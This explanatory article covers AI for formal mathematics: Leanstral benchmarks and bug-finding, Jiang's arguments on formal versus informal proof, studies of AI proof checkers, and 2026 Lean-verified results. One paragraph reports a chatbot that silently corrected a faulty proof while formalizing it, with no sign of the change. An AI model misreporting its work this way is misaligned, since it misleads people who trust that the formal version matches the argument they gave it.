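Newer comparisons use harder problems. Lean's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* ranks provers on difficult formalization problems, and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover is first with 264 solved.

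### Work in a real repository

The team built FLTEval to measure performance outside competitions, using pull requests (proposed changes) to a project formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. For each request, a model must complete all the proofs and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. In March, Mistral AI compared Leanstral with three models from Anthropic. The table adds the July results for Leanstral 1.5.

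| Model | FLTEval score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.0 | $184 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Leanstral, one attempt | 21.9 | $18 |
| Leanstral, two attempts | 26.3 | $36 |
| Leanstral, 16 attempts | 31.9 | $290 |
| Leanstral 1.5, one attempt | 28.9 | not given |
| Leanstral 1.5, eight attempts | 43.2 | about one-seventh of Opus 4.6 |

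The July announcement gives 31.9 as the old model's score with eight attempts, but the March figures give 31.0 for eight attempts and 31.9 for sixteen. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

On a single attempt, Leanstral 1.5 was still well behind Opus 4.6. With eight attempts it came out ahead, and all eight together cost much less than the Opus run. Running a cheap model several times is reasonable for proofs, since Lean can identify an attempt that works. Lean cannot do the same for definitions, so a user with eight different versions might still have to read them to find the right one.

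### Proving properties of software

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 mainly on mathematics but also tested it on computer programs. One task was to prove that the time needed to insert or delete an item in an AVL tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. AVL trees store data in a branching structure and rearrange themselves to stay balanced. Leanstral first proved that an insertion takes at most 48 steps for each level of the tree, plus a constant. It then proved that the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, which completed the proof for insertion. It also proved the result for deletion. The task took 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions.

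The property was known in advance in this case, but not in a second experiment, in which Mistral AI used Leanstral to search for bugs in 57 code repositories. A tool called Aeneas translated code from the programming language Rust into Lean. Leanstral then inferred the programmer's intentions and wrote properties that correct code should satisfy. It had four attempts to prove each property and, if all four failed, four more to disprove it.

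The search flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to genuine bugs, including five not previously reported on GitHub. The other 36, about three in four, were not bugs. A formal proof can show that a program violates a property, but not that the programmer wanted the property to hold. If Leanstral infers the wrong intention, it can correctly prove a violation in harmless code. A person therefore has to review the flags, although 47 across 57 repositories is a manageable number.

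One of the genuine bugs was in varinteger, a library that stores whole numbers compactly. It uses zigzag encoding, which represents 0, −1, 1, −2 and so on as 0, 1, 2, 3. The decoding function added 1 to its input, so the largest number that fits in 64 bits caused an overflow. This crashed the program in debug mode and silently produced wrong data in release mode. Mistral AI argues that ordinary testing would typically miss this case, although careful testers often try the largest possible input. Leanstral had the advantage of finding the bug without anyone having to choose that input.

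## Jiang's arguments about formal and informal mathematics

Leanstral learned from a proof assistant that checked its attempts. In his general writing, which includes two posts on his website and the abstracts of two talks, Jiang mainly asks whether AI needs such a checker to master mathematics.

### Two arguments from 2023

In *From benchmark-centric to human-centric*, a February talk at Cambridge, Jiang (2023) observed that deep learning for mathematics had advanced quickly but that few people who formalize mathematics were using it. In the abstract, he said he would argue against the field's "benchmark-centric mindset" and present work that builds on people's experience of formalizing. The criticism applies to some of his own papers, since *Thor* and *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* reported their success mainly as benchmark scores. The chatbot study with volunteer mathematicians was closer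 to what he recommended.

On 18 December 2023, Jiang wrote up his impressions of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He thought the most advanced language models could not reliably check even very simple steps of abstract reasoning, so one of his priorities for the field was a verifier (a model that judges whether reasoning is correct) that worked beyond simple arithmetic.

The conference had left him less confident that fine-tuning an existing language model (training it further on a smaller, more focused dataset) would produce a good one. Such models learn by imitating internet text, which he did not expect to teach them mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning might add knowledge or put a model in a more mathematical mode, but he thought it would struggle to teach a complicated new skill. Formal proof offered a reliable but conservative and inflexible signal. He recommended trying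 both approaches.

He also pointed out that models' training data rarely shows how people find proofs, because mathematicians publish finished proofs without the failed attempts behind them. He suggested having language models reconstruct the missing work, or encouraging mathematicians to write more of it down.

### The December 2024 essay

Jiang argues his position most fully in an essay from 10 December 2024 about why someone who wants "mathematical superintelligence" would work on language models. He wrote it mainly to justify to himself his move from proof assistants to informal reasoning.

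At Jiang's PhD examination, an examiner asked him whether teaching formal mathematics to AI might be futile, given that human mathematics ends up post-rigorous. The term refers to the last of three stages into which the mathematician Terence Tao divides mathematical education. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn calculus through slopes and areas. In the rigorous stage, they learn it again with precise definitions and proofs. In the post-rigorous stage, mathematicians rely on intuition again, but can turn it into a rigorous argument when they need to. Jiang asked his two examiners where they would place current AI, and they put it between pre-rigorous and rigorous. He therefore answered that "formal mathematics is the necessary path to post-rigorous artificial intelligence".

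In the essay, he calls it a "huge issue" that this answer assumes AI must develop in the same way as people. He therefore compares how the two learn.

Jiang starts the comparison with the training signal, the information a learner uses to improve. He suggests that intelligence is roughly proportional to the quantity of data (or perhaps its logarithm) multiplied by the quality of the signal. This is a rule of thumb, and he offers no measurements to support it. A good signal is accurate, informative and diverse. A human teacher provides a rich signal by explaining where and why a mistake happened, or by giving a stuck student a hint. Training a language model compresses all of this into a single number. A proof assistant's verdict is very accurate but not very informative, since a pass or fail does not show which idea was the good one.

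Jiang thinks that even non-experts are consistently better than AI at credit assignment, which means finding the steps that made a solution succeed or fail. He tentatively suggests that this is because people mostly do it in conversation and seldom write it down online. AI's advantage is scale. Developers can run many copies of a model, and a model could read every mathematics paper on the internet's main preprint server in a very short time, although Jiang adds that reading the papers is not the same as understanding them.

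He then questions what he calls a myth, the argument many researchers make that checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a model can improve itself by expert iteration, training on those of its own proofs that pass a check. Jiang accepts that the gap exists for people but doubts that it carries over to AI. The theoretical argument rests on comparing the cost of checking a proof with the cost of searching every possibility, yet people often find proofs that are hundreds of pages long, which suggests that the theory is a poor guide to the problems they work on. Models have also seen far fewer examples of checking than of proving. Checking might therefore be as hard for an AI as proving, or harder.

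Jiang thought that if good signals were this scarce, developers might eventually have to build a formal system and a way to translate between it and ordinary language. He described the effort as large but fixed, whereas the computing power needed to make up for poor signals could keep growing. He did not expect the leading developers to build such a system until formal methods had become their easiest option.

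In the meantime, he thought, anyone who wanted to do well in mathematics needed the best general models. Informal training was still improving quickly, and a new general model could make a specialized formal project obsolete, as OpenAI's o1 had done to many reasoning tasks. He would push informal methods as hard as he could. If this helped others realize sooner that formal tools were crucial, he would consider his mission accomplished. If informal mathematics alone led to superintelligence, he would "very happily" accept that he had been wrong. This is a demanding test, since an informal system could solve many hard problems without reaching superintelligence.

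In *The realist's guide to AI for formal maths research*, a June talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Jiang (2025) discussed how the incentives of industry and academia differ, where they conflict and how they might align. The abstract does not include his conclusions. Three months after the talk, he announced Mistral AI's formal mathematics team.

### Is checking easier than proving?

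Jiang's doubt about checking applies to models that judge informal proofs, not to a proof assistant's kernel, which follows fixed rules and needs no training data. In 2022 his team used the gap between proving and checking by retraining Thor on proofs that Isabelle had accepted. However, a person or a model still has to judge whether the formal statement is faithful to the informal one.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both skills in *AdvancedMathBench*. They gave ten models 245 university-level problems to prove. They also had the models judge 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already marked as valid or invalid. The table shows results for five of the models.

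| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Most of the models were too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover but accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5's rejection rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when the team also required a correct explanation of what was wrong, which supports Jiang's view that AI is weak at credit assignment. Faulty reasoning and structural flaws, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted but only 30% of its own failures as a prover. This suggests that avoiding an error and spotting it in someone else's proof are partly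 separate skills.

These results don't establish that checking is harder than proving. Someone guessing at random would judge about half of the proofs correctly but wouldn't be able to prove a theorem, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly. The team had also selected proofs that were hard to judge.

Models did better on competition problems. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, averaged each model's accuracy on valid and invalid olympiad proofs. The scores ran from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a narrow range given how much the models differ in size. The small models tended either to repeat a proof's faulty reasoning or to supply a missing argument and then accept the proof. One remedy was to ask the model to repair the proof and to reject the original if the repair was substantial.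 The team combined 12 judgements from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the judgements were favourable. On one of the three datasets, this raised the small model's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, so a single general prompt had evidently not brought out all of its ability to check proofs.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, starting with a 35-billion-parameter model and using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. Its combined score on 94 held-out proofs rose from 61.5 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. If a few thousand examples can make that much difference, a shortage of checking data was probably a large part of the problem, as Jiang suspected in 2024. But the result counts against his 2023 doubt that fine-tuning would produce a good verifier, although he was talking about the models of the time. The trained verifier still accepted 15%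 of the invalid proofs, so it cannot replace a kernel.

Imperfect checkers can still be useful to people. In November 2026 Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that several readers used AI models to find problems in the draft within about eight hours.

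### Reasoning Arena

Even an accurate check can leave a model with nothing to learn from, and *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a remedy. Jiang is the last of its five authors and is listed at Mistral AI, where the first author, Han Zhou, did the work as an intern.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses A = (R − μ)/(σ + ε) for each attempt, where R is the attempt's mark, μ is the group's average, σ is the spread of the marks, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, R equals μ and A is zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from the group and the computing time is wasted.

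Reasoning Arena sends only these groups to a second language model, which judges the written reasoning of two attempts at a time. The judge compares each new attempt with up to three earlier ones: the best, the worst and the median so far. The system then estimates a strength β for each attempt, using a standard formula in which attempt i beats attempt j with probability 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi)). A group of eight requires at most 18 comparisons, compared with 28 for every possible pair. The strengths, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, replace the uninformative marks.

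The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in several ways and averaged its scores on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Source of the training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 46.3 |
| Judge scores every attempt separately | 47.3 |
| Judge runs a tournament for every group | 51.6 |
| Answer check, with tournaments only where it gives no signal | 53.9 |

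The judge therefore worked best as a supplement to the exact check. This result fits the essay's point that a signal should be informative as well as accurate. It is weaker evidence that models can check proofs, because the judge only had to choose the better of two attempts and was much larger than the model being trained.

### What formal and informal methods achieved in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examined in his Xena post. About 45% of the papers included some Lean code. The rest had only an informal argument, which suggests how far informal reasoning had come. A sign error had already led to the retraction of three papers. That is under 1% of the release, but the figure includes only errors found so far.

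The Lean code did not always verify a paper's main theorem either. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

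Even when the main statement matches, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They argue that the Lean check cannot show that the written proof is correct, though they accept that it establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

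Formal checking can also be part of the search for a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent working in Lean settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A simpler agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

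Autoformalization has grown from single statements to whole books. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize 39 sections of a standard textbook. The agents wrote all 85,472 lines of Isabelle code and proved 806 results in 24 working days. Much as in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, they outlined proofs and used Sledgehammer to fill the gaps, breaking any step that failed into smaller ones. However, they defined topology from scratch, so their results do not connect with Isabelle's existing library.

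Autoformalization later extended to research mathematics. *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) reports that Gauss, an agent from the company Math Inc., helped a team formalize a prize-winning proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, then formalized the 24-dimensional case end to end.

The strongest case for formal proof is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November 2026. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for any referee to check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, so faithful translation was not a problem. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved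 exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Other theorems lack such a ready-made statement. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Jiang's description of the effort as "large but constant" therefore looks optimistic, since each new area may need its own definitions and someone to check them.

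His prediction that developers would turn to formal methods has held up better. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean-verified proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP are different, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. But the companies still use informal mathematics. Earlier in the year, Claude obtained a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis and wrote it up as a paper. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the paper while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

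Formal proof has thus become the best way to establish that a very long AI proof is correct. Jiang's argument that AI needs it to discover such proofs remains open. The two-way translation he wanted is also incomplete. AI can now turn large amounts of ordinary mathematics into formal proof, but nobody has yet turned the Riemann proof into something a mathematician could read.

### Superintelligence and safety

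Jiang's Ingeniøren biography lists "superintelligence safe and aligned by design" among his research aims, along with "planet-scale autoformalization" and collaboration between people and AI. It does not explain what "by design" would involve or whether formal proof would play a part.

People working on AI safety have taken an interest in his research. In September 2024, Omohundro shared the thesis on a mailing list for guaranteed safe AI, the effort to get mathematical assurances about how AI systems will behave. Jiang did not post in the thread, and the replies were about OpenAI's o1. He appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or regulation.
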